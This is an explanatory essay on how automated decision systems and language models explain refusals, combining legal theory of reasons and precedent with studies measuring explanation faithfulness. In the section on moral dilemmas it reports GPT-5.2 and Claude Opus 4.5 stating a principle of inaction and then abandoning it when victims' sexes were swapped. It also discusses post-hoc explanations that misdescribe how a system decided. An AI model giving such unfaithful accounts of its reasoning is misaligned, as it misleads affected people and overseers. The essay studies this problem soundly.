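Of 17,859 explanations that set out one reason in full, 37% failed, meaning the applicant would have been refused again after acting on them. Most of the failed explanations were true, so checking whether an explanation contained a true reason did not help find them. On refusals with several reasons, this check scored 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

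Language models that graded the explanations had the same problem. When Arunkumar V had three of them grade whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations at least four out of five. When the question was whether acting on the explanation would work, the best grader scored 0.97 on the same scale and the worst 0.67. An auditor should ask the second question, and should first test the grading model on cases with known answers.

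Some remedies worked much better than others. Telling three small models to state exactly what the applicant would need to change made almost no difference. Telling models to name every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points, but the explanations grew longer and most of the small models cited more irrelevant facts. Most small models also did better when they wrote to the applicant with no length limit, largely because they wrote more. Extra reasoning raised four models from a range of 40–77% to 89–99%. When the rule program supplied the complete list of reasons, three small models averaged 95%. An authority whose rule system makes the decision can supply that list itself, which seems safer than relying on the language model to find every reason.

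A recourse-valid explanation can still give bad advice, because it passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even a change it doesn't suggest. When three small models told applicants what to change, more than 80% of their explanations proposed something usable, but following that advice exactly as given reversed the refusal only 17% to 21% of the time. Some refusals cannot be reversed. Under the housing rules, for example, certain convictions for producing methamphetamine bar a person permanently. Arunkumar V did not measure whether models tell people in this position that no change will help. A letter that listed every ground for refusal without saying that one was permanent could lead someone to fix the others for nothing.

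### The housing refusal, rewritten

Suppose the family had argued that its income was low and its house was unfit to live in, and had enclosed a letter from a builder. A judge answering the family might write:

> We cannot offer you public housing. You told us that your income is low, and it is within our limit and did not count against you. You also told us that your house is not fit to live in, and your builder wrote that nobody should live there until the roof is replaced. If that were right, owning the house would not prevent us from admitting you. But our inspector went inside and found that the leak affects only the attic and that the bedrooms are dry and safe. We relied on the inspector because your builder saw the house only from the street. Your assets also come to $130,000, which is over our limit of $100,000. Either the house or the assets would be enough for a refusal, so changing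 only one of them will not get you admitted. Money from selling the house may count as an asset, so we suggest talking to us before you sell. If the inspector missed something or our figure is wrong, you can send us evidence and we will look again.

The family may still think the inspector is wrong, but it knows what to dispute. Such a letter may or may not make the family more willing to accept the refusal.

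A rule program could produce the paragraph about assets and the warning that both obstacles matter, but not the paragraph about the roof, because it receives "owns a suitable home" as a fact that someone else has already decided. Applicants often want to dispute this kind of fact. Recourse validity does not test whether it is true, so the letter would pass even if the inspector had visited the wrong house.

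### Answering an argument that had no effect

A language model could write the paragraph about the roof even if the builder's letter had no influence on the refusal. If the deciding system is a scoring model that takes only numbers and never receives the letter, the letter certainly had no influence, and the list of the scoring model's inputs is enough to show that the paragraph is made up.

If the deciding system does read the builder's letter, the operator could test whether the letter affects the decision by running four versions of the file. Besides the original, one version would omit the letter and another would replace it with much stronger evidence, such as a city order condemning the house. The fourth would replace it with an irrelevant document of the same length, in case the system responds to the file's length. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so the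 operator would need to run each version many times. The operator would also have to set the family's assets below the limit in every version, so that the assets do not hide the effect of the evidence about the house.

If the system refuses the family in 48 of 50 runs with the builder's letter, 49 without it, and 47 with the city's order, evidence about the house has almost no effect on the decision, and the paragraph about the inspector doesn't explain the refusal. If the order reduced the refusals to 3, the claim to have weighed the builder's opinion would be much more believable. Removing the letter is a less informative test, because a system that weighed the letter and found it weak should refuse the family with or without it.

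The tester should also read the explanations from these runs. If they dismiss the city's order as fluently as the original explanation dismissed the builder's letter, the operator should not send them to anyone. A good result would show that the system responds to this kind of evidence, but it would not prove that the system properly considered the builder's letter in the original run.

### When the reasons do not settle the matter

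Suppose instead that two families qualify for housing, but only one apartment is available. One family has a sick child and the other is about to be evicted. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a decision is justified only if the reason the winner won also explains to the loser why they lost. He thought judges who look hard enough will almost always find that one side has the better case.

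Miller disagrees in *Permissive Justification*, arguing that reasons can conflict without either side defeating the other, because they are equally strong or because there is no common scale for comparing them. The decision-maker is then fully justified in choosing either option, but has no decisive reason to give the loser.

One of Miller's examples is *Morrison v Thoelke*, a 1963 Florida case about a sale of property. Someone accepted an offer by post and tried to withdraw the acceptance before it arrived. The court had to decide whether an acceptance takes effect on posting or on receipt. It had no earlier decision of its own to follow, and other courts and scholars were divided. It chose posting, and admitted that the balance might have tipped only "near imperceptively". The losing side learned that the court had chosen between two respectable rules, and probably no one could honestly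 have told them more.

In other cases, a rule about the burden of proof breaks the tie. In *State v Rose* (1973), a driver hit a pedestrian without being negligent and drove on for more than 600 feet. On the evidence, the victim was about equally likely to have died on impact or while being dragged by the car. The driver was guilty of homicide only if the victim died while being dragged, and the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so the court acquitted him. A court can explain this to the prosecution without pretending that the defence's account was more likely.

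Scoring systems can hide such ties. If one family scores 0.7012 and the other 0.7009, the first gets the apartment, and a language model asked to explain the result will probably come up with a reason why the second family needs it less. The difference in scores may come from something neither family would accept as relevant. Miller discusses a music competition in which two players are equally good. The judges cannot give the prize to the better-looking one, because the players did not ask them to judge looks.

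Some legal philosophers think judges must write as though the law favored one side even when it did not, out of respect for the loser's appeal to the law. A housing authority choosing between two eligible families has less need to do this. It could treat scores within a certain margin as equal and announce in advance that the earlier application wins ties. It could then tell the losing family that its claim was as strong as the other's, but that the other family applied first. To set the margin, the authority would need to measure how much a score changes when someone rewords an application without altering the facts, because a gap smaller than that is no reason to prefer either family.

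## Stating a rule and being held to it

When a housing authority tells a family that it lost a tie because the other family applied first, it also tells everyone else how it will settle the next tie. Judges do something similar whenever they give a reason. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, explained why in the article *Giving Reasons* (1995) and restated the argument in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), an introduction to legal reasoning.

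### From a reason to a commitment

Schauer begins by observing that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a donor tells a friend, "I give money to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa." The decision concerns one charity, but the reason covers every charity that does the same work. The friend can therefore ask for a donation to another such charity. The donor might point to a difference between the two, or might have no money left, but can't dismiss the request as unrelated to the reason they gave.

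Courts' reasons have the same structure. In *Knight v. Kaiser* (1957), a parent whose son had suffocated under a sand pile sued, arguing that the pile was an "attractive nuisance", a legal term for a danger on someone's land that is likely to tempt children. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim by explaining why sand piles in general are not attractive nuisances. That reason covered every sand pile in the state, not just the one in the case, so another parent with a similar claim would have had good grounds to expect to lose.

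Schauer argues that a court should stick to the reasons it gives, and compares giving a reason to making a promise. People rely on the reasons courts give, and it is wrong to lead people to rely on something and then take it away. A court that gives a reason therefore takes on a prima facie commitment (one that holds unless something stronger outweighs it) to decide later cases in line with that reason. A later court can still find a relevant difference between the cases, but according to *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the lawyer who wants the court to depart from its earlier words bears the burden of persuasion.

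Lawyers call a decision "unprincipled" when the court is later unwilling to follow its own reason. Schauer's example is *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from owning homes because of their race. The constitutional guarantee of equal treatment restrains the state, not private citizens, so the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when the state's courts enforce it. That reason would also cover a will with a racist condition, or a property owner who uses trespass law to remove people because of their race, but the Court did not apply it to such cases. Schauer sees this as a sign that the Court did not take its own reason very seriously.

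The comparison with promising fits AI systems less well. A scoring model never receives the letters that explain its scores, and a language model working on one file usually has no record of the reasons it gave the previous applicant. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that reasons can also be precedents that bind the decision-maker. With an AI system, the housing authority has to make that commitment, because it sends the letters and can replace a system whose decisions contradict them. A reason that a model generates is better treated as a description of how it decides, and later decisions can show whether that description is right.

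### Making a rule from one case

Ten years after *Giving Reasons*, Schauer questioned whether judges are well placed to state general rules (*Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, 2005). He argued that a judge deciding one case will tend to think it more typical than it is. This challenges the traditional view that a live dispute helps judges state rules because it shows them the real people and events a rule must deal with.

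In *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), Sherwin describes the psychology behind this worry. Vivid facts come to mind more easily than background probabilities, and a judge who has framed a problem around one consideration may overlook others. Judges also want to do right by the people in front of them. The cases they see are unrepresentative, because people are more likely to sue where a rule works badly. A rule that gives the right answer 99 times in 100 may be very good, but a court that keeps seeing the exceptions may decide to change it.

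Suppose most of a refused family's $130,000 is compensation for an injury to their child. A sympathetic judge might rule that compensation does not count as an asset. The family would get its home, but under the same rule so would the next applicant, even with $2 million from a settlement.

Schauer suggested that courts decide on narrow grounds and wait until they have seen more cases before announcing a general rule. He did not conclude that legislatures make better rules, since legislators also react to striking events.

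Sherwin agrees with most of this but thinks that two old habits of judges partly correct the bias. Before changing a rule, a judge reads earlier decisions, and so usually finds at least one other situation in which the rule worked well. Judges also look for analogies. In one of Sherwin's examples, the owner of the land above a cave and the owner of its entrance both claim the cave. Earlier courts have held that minerals belong to whoever owns the surface. To justify giving the cave to the surface owner too, the court needs a rule, not just the fact that caves and minerals both lie underground. It might hold that landowners own everything under their land, on the grounds that such a rule is easy to apply and causes few disputes. Comparing the cases makes the judge consider situations beyond the one at hand, and tends to keep the new rule modest. Sherwin has no data on how well these habits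 correct the bias, and admits that their effect depends on judges keeping them up without thinking about them too hard.

A language model that explains a single refusal also works from a single file, so it can easily state a rule that fits that file and few others. Its operator, however, can do what Sherwin's judge does, on a much larger scale. If a draft letter attributes a refusal to assets above $100,000, the operator can search ten thousand past decisions for families with more than that. If the system admitted 400 such families, the stated rule is wrong or leaves something out, and the authority can discover this before it sends the letter.

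### Narrow reasons

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) gives a different argument for saying little. People in a legal dispute can often agree on the result and on a fairly specific explanation for it while disagreeing about fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they look for something more particular that they can all accept. Sunstein thinks this helps keep society stable and lets people with different convictions show each other respect. For example, some housing officials may believe that public housing is for the poorest families, and others that it is for those in the most urgent need. They can still agree that a family above the asset limit does not qualify, and a letter citing the limit does not have to settle their argument.

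A more abstract reason also binds a court in more cases. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives because such bans intrude on privacy. People could then rely on a right to privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* points out that a court may give a narrow reason because it understands that what it says now will limit what it can do in cases it cannot yet foresee, and not because it is lazy or careless.

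But narrow reasons give other people less guidance. This matters especially for a supreme court, which decides few cases and guides many lower courts. A housing authority decides many similar cases, so it has more experience to base a rule on and more applicants who want to know the rule.

A narrow reason can still be definite. "Families with assets above $100,000 do not qualify" covers only one ground for refusal, but anyone can apply it to the next family. No one could use "Your circumstances do not show sufficient need" to decide an application, although it seems to cover all of them.

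### Prediction as a test

If a stated reason accurately describes how a system decides, knowing it should help someone predict the system's next decisions. A model's simulatability is how well an observer can predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure how much a language model's self-explanations reveal.

In their test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it might read a description of a patient and predict whether the patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, then sees the question, the answer and a description of a slightly different patient, and predicts what the first model will answer about the new patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Finally, the first model answers the new question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

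Let A₀ be the share of correct predictions without explanations and A₁ the share with them. The normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose an observer predicts a housing system's decisions on 100 altered files and gets 70 right without the system's explanations and 79 right with them. The explanations reduce the observer's mistakes from 30 to 21, so the NSG is 9/30 = 0.30. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 14 mistakes and caused 5 new ones. An NSG of 1 means that the observer makes no mistakes with the explanations, 0 means that the explanations do not change the number of mistakes, and a negative value means that they increase it.

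Subtracting A₀ matters because some decisions are easy to predict. If a system refuses 95% of applicants, an observer can be right 95% of the time without reading any explanations. Dividing by 1 − A₀ accounts for how much room there was to improve. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives an NSG of 0.30. When A₀ is very close to 1, however, a few predictions can change the score a lot.

The choice of new cases matters just as much. An observer who trusted the letter to the family with the unlucky surname would wrongly predict that the model would admit the family with assets of $80,000. But if the tester only increased the family's assets, the observer's predictions would always be correct.

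Mayne and colleagues took their new cases from real data and allowed at most two features, such as age and cholesterol level, to differ from the original. Cases that differ too much start to test knowledge that the explanation doesn't cover. In an example they borrow from earlier research, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea only one. A reader still cannot predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't give a dollar bill's weight.

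### What the explanations of 18 models revealed

The study covered 18 models from five families released in 2025, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, and the others concerned employees who might leave their jobs, people's incomes, the results of a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as predictors and averaged their results.

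Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Correct predictions without explanations | Correct predictions with explanations | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
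| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not consistently better. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. This suggests that a short account, such as a refusal letter, can be more useful than the full record.

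Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The label is a little harsh, because the definition does not require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, and some cases may have been hard. But the NSG is an average over many explanations, and an affected person receives only one, so a model with a good average could still give that person a misleading explanation.

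The predictors were also language models, and not especially strong ones. The two most accurate gained about 5 percentage points from the explanations, largely because they made fewer mistakes to begin with, and the other three gained 11 or 12. These results do not establish how much a refused applicant would gain from an explanation. An authority could test this by giving its letters to members of the public and asking them to predict how the system would decide the next few cases.

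### Whether the explanation has to come from the model itself

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used only the top three models in each family so that the substitutes would be good.

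Self-explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage cannot come only from access to their own reasoning traces, because the Gemma models do not write these traces and still had a small advantage.

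The advantage is consistent, but the substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Another competent model could therefore have written most of what helped the predictors after seeing only the question and the answer. Part of the help may have been general. Without explanations, all five predictors too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer, and explanations cut this error roughly in half for the three weaker ones. A positive NSG on its own is weak evidence that a model has reported its own criteria. Comparing the model's explanation with an outsider's is a better test, and an authority could run it on its refusal letters.

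In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude pointed to a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. Either explanation could reasonably have justified that prediction, but they implied different rules for the next case, an employee with more education who had been at the company longer. As their explanations suggested, GPT-5.2 expected this employee to stay and Claude expected the employee to leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

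### A principle that lasted for one case

Explanations helped least with the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was only 6%, compared with 43% for one of the medical datasets. Explanations of moral choices made the predictions worse for all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, with an NSG of −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying that the numbers were equal and that it would therefore follow the principle of not taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women. The numbers were still equal and the principle still applied, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

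The first explanation is a respectable justification, since many philosophers think killing is worse than letting die. Someone who read only that explanation would have no reason to suspect the victims' sex mattered. Together, the two choices fit a preference for saving women better than a principle of inaction. They do not prove such a preference, because the researchers collected only one answer to each question and a model can answer differently on another run. But chance is a less likely explanation because two models from different companies made the same switch.

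It took years of later cases to show that the Supreme Court would not follow the reason it gave in *Shelley*. One additional question was enough to show the same of GPT-5.2, though somebody had to think of swapping the sexes. In the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were not more common when a person's race, sex or age was changed, but they were when education and occupation were. Mayne and colleagues suspect that such explanations mostly come from models' difficulty in putting the relevant considerations into words, and not usually from a hidden social bias. A tester who looked only for hidden bias would therefore miss many misleading explanations.

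### Systems without a rule to state

A points system like SCHUFA's has a rule that its operator can state in full. A model with hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another may have no rule much shorter than the model itself. A bank using such a model could say it refused someone because their debts were high for their income. This might be true of them and of very similar applicants, but false of someone ten years older with a different job.

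Mayne and colleagues found the same kind of limit with the language model Qwen3-32B, whose explanations became less useful as the new cases differed in more features. The bank can deal with this by promising less. It could run its model on altered versions of the application and tell the person that the bank would have accepted them if their debts had been below $4,000 and everything else had been the same. Such a definite commitment about a small range of cases would be of some use to this applicant, but other applicants would learn far less from it than landowners learned from the California court about sand piles.

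### Answers that vary

If a language model refuses a family in 60 out of 100 runs on the same file, no stated rule can predict its decisions on that file more than 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues measured how much such variation mattered by running two models many times on each question and calculating the score of an ideal observer who always knew each model's most likely answer. This observer's NSG would be 78% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations achieved 35%. Variation therefore accounted for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. Most of the rest arose because the explanations failed to account for choices that the models made fairly consistently.

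The researchers argue that a perfectly faithful explanation would mention such uncertainty, and report never seeing one that did. In the housing case, the authority would have to tell the family that the system might well have admitted them on another run. An authority would not want to send that letter, and would do better to run each file several times and give the cases with mixed results to an official, who can decide them for a reason the authority is prepared to apply again.

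### Reasons too vague to break

Courts sometimes state their reasons so loosely that nobody can tell what they have committed themselves to. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), the California Supreme Court let a mother who had seen a car kill her child claim damages for emotional distress. It counted in her favor, among other things, that she was near the accident and closely related to the victim. A cousin who had watched from across the street could not have told from this whether a similar claim would succeed. A court may have good reasons to leave such questions open, particularly in the first case of its kind, but the next person then has to go to court to find out.

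Language models can write any number of vague reasons. A letter might explain that, "having considered all the circumstances", the authority did not find the family's need sufficiently pressing. Any decision the system makes about the next family will be compatible with that sentence. A check that looked only for contradictions between letters and later decisions would find none, and the authority would appear to have followed its stated reasons. A prediction test is harder to satisfy with vague reasons. Observers who had read the letter would predict later decisions no better than observers who had not, so the letter's NSG would be close to zero.

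## Following and distinguishing earlier decisions

The court in *Dillon v. Legg* gave vague reasons but reached a definite result, which another mother who saw a car kill her child could rely on. Lawyers call an earlier decision that can be relied on in this way a precedent. When a precedent covers a new case, a common-law court must either follow it or distinguish it, which means declining to follow it by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases.

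Someone who comes to doubt an earlier choice normally just reconsiders it. A court must follow a precedent that it now believes to be wrong, unless it has the power to overrule it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses consistency as one justification for this duty. If nobody can change the first decision, the only way to treat two people in the same situation alike is to decide the second case the same way. Affected people make this argument without legal training, for example when they ask why a neighbor's claim succeeded and theirs did not.

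### What a court may do when it distinguishes

In the trust-property case, the court ruled that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust and without paying for it must return it. Suppose a second woman also receives trust property as a gift, but then uses it as security for a loan. Her case falls within the ruling, but a later court can still let her keep the property by ruling that recipients need not return it if they have relied on the gift to their disadvantage.

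According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that distinguishes an earlier decision faces only two formal limits. It must keep the factors in the earlier ruling, so that the new ruling is a narrower version of the old one, and the new ruling must still support the earlier result. The ruling about the loan meets both limits. It keeps the three original factors (trust property, breach of trust and no payment) and adds a fourth. The first recipient, who had not relied on the gift in this way, would still have to return it. The court could not rule that recipients who act in good faith may keep the property, because the first recipient acted in good faith and lost.

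These limits are loose enough that a court could make an exception for transfers made on a Tuesday if the first transfer was made on a Monday. The encyclopedia therefore argues that a court must also treat the precedent as correctly decided, so the new fact has to be a stronger reason against the earlier result than the first recipient's facts were. The day of the week does not meet this test, but a loan secured on the property does, because returning the property could leave the second woman worse off than if she had never received it. The legal scholar Larry Alexander doubts that courts can generally make such comparisons. Schauer would add a presumption against distinguishing, but the encyclopedia replies that courts do not usually start from one.

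Lower courts can distinguish the decisions of higher courts, although they cannot overrule them. A benefits office, or the software it uses, is in much the same position as the lowest court. It has no authority to overrule its superiors, but it constantly handles cases they did not foresee.

### Two models of how a precedent binds

The philosopher John Horty has turned these ideas into a theory precise enough to program. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) summarize it in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*. The theory describes a case by its factors, each favoring one side. A precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, which is the set of factors the decision-maker treated as enough for the winning side.

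Suppose a benefits office accepted a claim that arrived 40 days late because the claimant had been in hospital. She had also telephoned the office. The hospital stay and the call favored her, the delay counted against her, and the office gave the hospital stay as its reason. Horty's two models draw different conclusions from this decision:

- Reason model: {hospital} > {40 days late}
- Result model: {hospital, telephone call} > {40 days late}

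The reason model holds the office to its stated reason, while the result model assumes only that all the factors in the claimant's favor together outweighed all those against her. In both models, a winning set of factors still wins if more favorable factors are added or some opposing ones are removed. If X is the reason, the precedent implies that a set Y outweighs a set Z whenever Y contains all of X and Z contains only opposing factors from the precedent. The office may decide a new case either way, as long as its decisions never imply that two sets each outweigh the other.

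In new case A, a claimant was in hospital and claimed 40 days late, but did not telephone. Under the reason model, the office must accept the claim. Refusing would rank the delay above the hospital stay, and the office has already said that the hospital stay was enough. Under the result model, the office could refuse, because the precedent might have depended on the telephone call. It could also refuse under the two formal limits, read literally, by narrowing its rule to "accept if the claimant was in hospital and telephoned". This rule keeps the original factor and still supports the first result.

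New case B has all the facts of the precedent, but this claimant has also claimed late before. Both models permit a refusal, because the precedent did not involve weighing a hospital stay against a record of lateness. The office has to state the earlier late claim as its ground for distinguishing the precedent. If it gave only the 40-day delay as its reason, it would contradict the precedent under the reason model, even though the refusal itself is permissible.

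The wording of the reason also affects the next claimant. If the office cites only B's earlier late claim as its reason for refusing, the reason model requires it to refuse another hospital patient with the same history whose claim is only two days late. If it cites both the history and the 40-day delay, it can still accept that patient's claim.

### Explaining why a precedent applies

An office may have to explain why it follows a precedent, as well as why it departs from one. In *Pepa v Canada* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada set aside a decision partly because officials had followed precedents without explaining why those precedents applied. *Don't Just Do It—justify It!* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Torys, sets out the facts. Dorinela Pepa arrived in Canada with a permanent resident visa as her father's dependent child. She told the immigration officer that she had recently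 married, which led to a hearing, and her visa expired before the hearing began. The hearing ended with an order barring her for five years from Canada, where her family now lived.

The law gives a right of appeal to a foreigner "who holds a permanent resident visa". The Immigration Appeal Division decided that Pepa no longer held one and so could not appeal. One of the cases it relied on, *Hundal*, interpreted an older provision, and several of the Division's own earlier decisions simply followed *Hundal*. Another case concerned a visa that the authorities had revoked, whereas Pepa's had expired.

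The majority held that officials could not reasonably rely on "clearly inapplicable or distinguishable case law" without explaining why it was still relevant. They also faulted the division's reading of the statute and its failure to consider how the decision would affect Pepa. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2025) reports the majority's conclusion that the visa has to be valid when the person arrives. Two dissenting judges thought the case about the revoked visa depended on whether the visa was valid, and so also covered expired visas. Competent judges can therefore disagree about whether a difference matters, even when they agree on the facts.

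In *A Pepa Talk on Reasonableness Review and Remedies*, on the blog Administrative Law Matters, Daly points out that repeating the division's assumption in a series of decisions did not make it more justified. He still values consistency, and thinks it "often better to be consistently wrong than consistently inconsistent". He advises tribunals to go back to the source of a precedent and check, even briefly, what it covers and why.

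Software could repeat the division's mistake on a large scale. If a language model looks up similar refusals, cites them, and adds its own to the collection, a hundred letters may soon depend on one decision made under a repealed rule. An auditor can follow the citations back to that first decision and check whether the rule it applied and its important facts match the present case.

### Explaining an output by citing cases

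Liu and colleagues observe that a body of precedents and a classifier, a program that sorts cases into outcomes, both map facts to results. An operator can therefore treat the past cases a classifier learned from as its case law. Prakken and Ratsma's method explains an output as an argument about such cases. One side cites a past case with the same outcome, and the other looks for differences. In new case A, the first side would say that the office had accepted an equally late claim from another hospital patient. The second would reply that the other patient had telephoned.

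A related method lets more specific cases override more general ones. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives an example in which the record contains one homicide case, which ended in a conviction. The method predicts a conviction for a defendant who killed in self-defence, because no past case gives weight to self-defence. If the court acquits this defendant, the method predicts acquittals for later defendants with the same two facts. An explanation based on this method can show a defendant what is missing from the record, such as a past case that gives weight to self-defence.

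An explanation by precedent can be a good justification for a decision and still be unfaithful to how the classifier reached it. A program can search for a supporting case after the classifier has produced its output, and that case may have had almost no effect on the output.

Past cases may also contradict one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example involving two companies that had protected their trade secrets in the same way. One won its case although it had disclosed its secret to outsiders. The other lost although it had disclosed nothing and the defendant had deceived it. The second company had the stronger claim in every recorded respect, so a later company could find support for either result. Common-law courts deal with such conflicts by preferring more recent decisions from higher courts. An authority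 could similarly prefer its appeal officers' decisions to those of its software.

Van Woerkom, Grossi, Prakken and Verheij have taken Horty's theory from invented cases to real data. An authority could apply the theory to its own records by counting the decisions that conflict with at least one other. Some conflicts would turn out to be mistakes, and others would disappear once somebody read the full files and found a relevant fact missing from the record.

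### How well language models distinguish cases

A language model can easily list the differences between cases, but working out which ones matter is harder. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this on artificial trade-secret disputes. They call a difference significant if one side can use it in argument and the other side has no good answer. In the benefits example, the missing telephone call suggests that the claimant in case A did not keep the office informed. If that claimant had sent a letter instead, the missing call would hardly matter, because the letter would have kept the office informed.

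The researchers generated 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors in each case. For the harder tasks they also supplied a diagram linking the factors to broader legal concerns. A program determined the correct answers using fixed rules. All the models found every difference between the cases. When they had to judge whether each side could emphasize or play down a particular difference, the five reasoning models scored between 65% and 92%, and GPT-5 scored highest. When they had to find all the significant differences in a pair, the same models scored between 11% and 34%. A version of Qwen3 that did not reason before answering scored zero.

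The marking was strict, because a model got no credit if it missed even one significant difference. The models also date from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do better. Zhang and colleagues found that models wrote more reasoning when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (pieces of words) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. They suspect unfocused overthinking, but hard questions may take longer and also cause more mistakes. A long reasoning trace is not a sign that a model has distinguished a precedent properly.

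Models have also had trouble identifying how later courts treated a precedent. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave four models passages from real judgments and asked how each judgment had treated an earlier case. The best score on 239 citations was 79% with five broad labels, such as "limited or distinguished", and 68% with finer ones. But "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the citations, so a program that always chose it would have scored 65% on the broad labels.

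Overruled cases pose a greater danger, because a decision that relies on one may have no legal basis. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier case or cases each had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 73% of 236 opinions and GPT-5 on 71%. GPT-5 was correct on 82% of opinions from after 1953 but only 35% of the 17 from before 1882. A benefits office can avoid this risk with its own decisions by marking the ones it no longer follows.

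### What past decisions do to a new one

A model that reads precedents well might still use them badly. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied this with requests for refunds, repairs and similar benefits. Their main experiment used 65 close calls under nine real policies, which they paraphrased. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved each request on some attempts and refused it on others. They then showed it three past cases that were near-copies of the request, with a few details changed so that the past cases clearly deserved either approval or refusal. Separately, they changed the decisions recorded for those cases. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request:

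| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Refused | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "refused" to "approved" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 42 percentage points. Across three models and two sets of policies, the effect ranged from 31 to 54 points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved refusal, perhaps because the new request looked weak beside stronger ones. The drop was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have refused.

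Horty's theory helps separate good uses of precedent from bad ones in these results. If an office has approved weaker requests, consistency requires it to approve a stronger one, and DeepSeek approved most often in that situation. But a refusal of a weaker request gives no reason to refuse a stronger one. When the past cases deserved refusal, adding the word "refused" to them still cut approvals from 59% to 29%. DeepSeek appears to have treated distinguishable cases as if they settled the matter, much as the Immigration Appeal Division did. The comparison is rough, because some past cases may have been weaker than the request in one respect and stronger in another.

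One request was for a refund on a game bought on Steam, an online store, after an update removed the game's cooperative mode. DeepSeek refused the refund in all six attempts when given three past refusals, and granted it in all six when the same cases were marked "approved". In an approval that Yao and colleagues quote, DeepSeek mentioned "similar past cases" in its stated reason. That part of the explanation passes a counterfactual test, since changing the past decisions changed the outcome.

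It also means that errors in the record spread. When the researchers reversed the quarter of stored decisions most likely to come up in a search, new decisions shifted by about 40 points in the direction of the errors. Having a model decide each past case again from its facts before showing it reduced the shift to less than 10 points. But the checking models also made mistakes, and the method missed its goal on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

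An authority can still reasonably give its software past decisions to work from. Yao and colleagues cite Chen and Zhang (2025), who found that in most of the communities they studied, decisions guided by precedents matched the right answers better than decisions guided by high-level rules.

### A record that affected people could cite

An AI system's earlier decisions can serve as precedents only if someone keeps them in a usable form. For each decision, an authority would need to store the relevant facts, the outcome, the reason, the version of the system, and any later correction by an official. People should be able to search the record by fact, not just by case number, so that someone who claimed late because they were in hospital can find decisions about other claimants who were in hospital.

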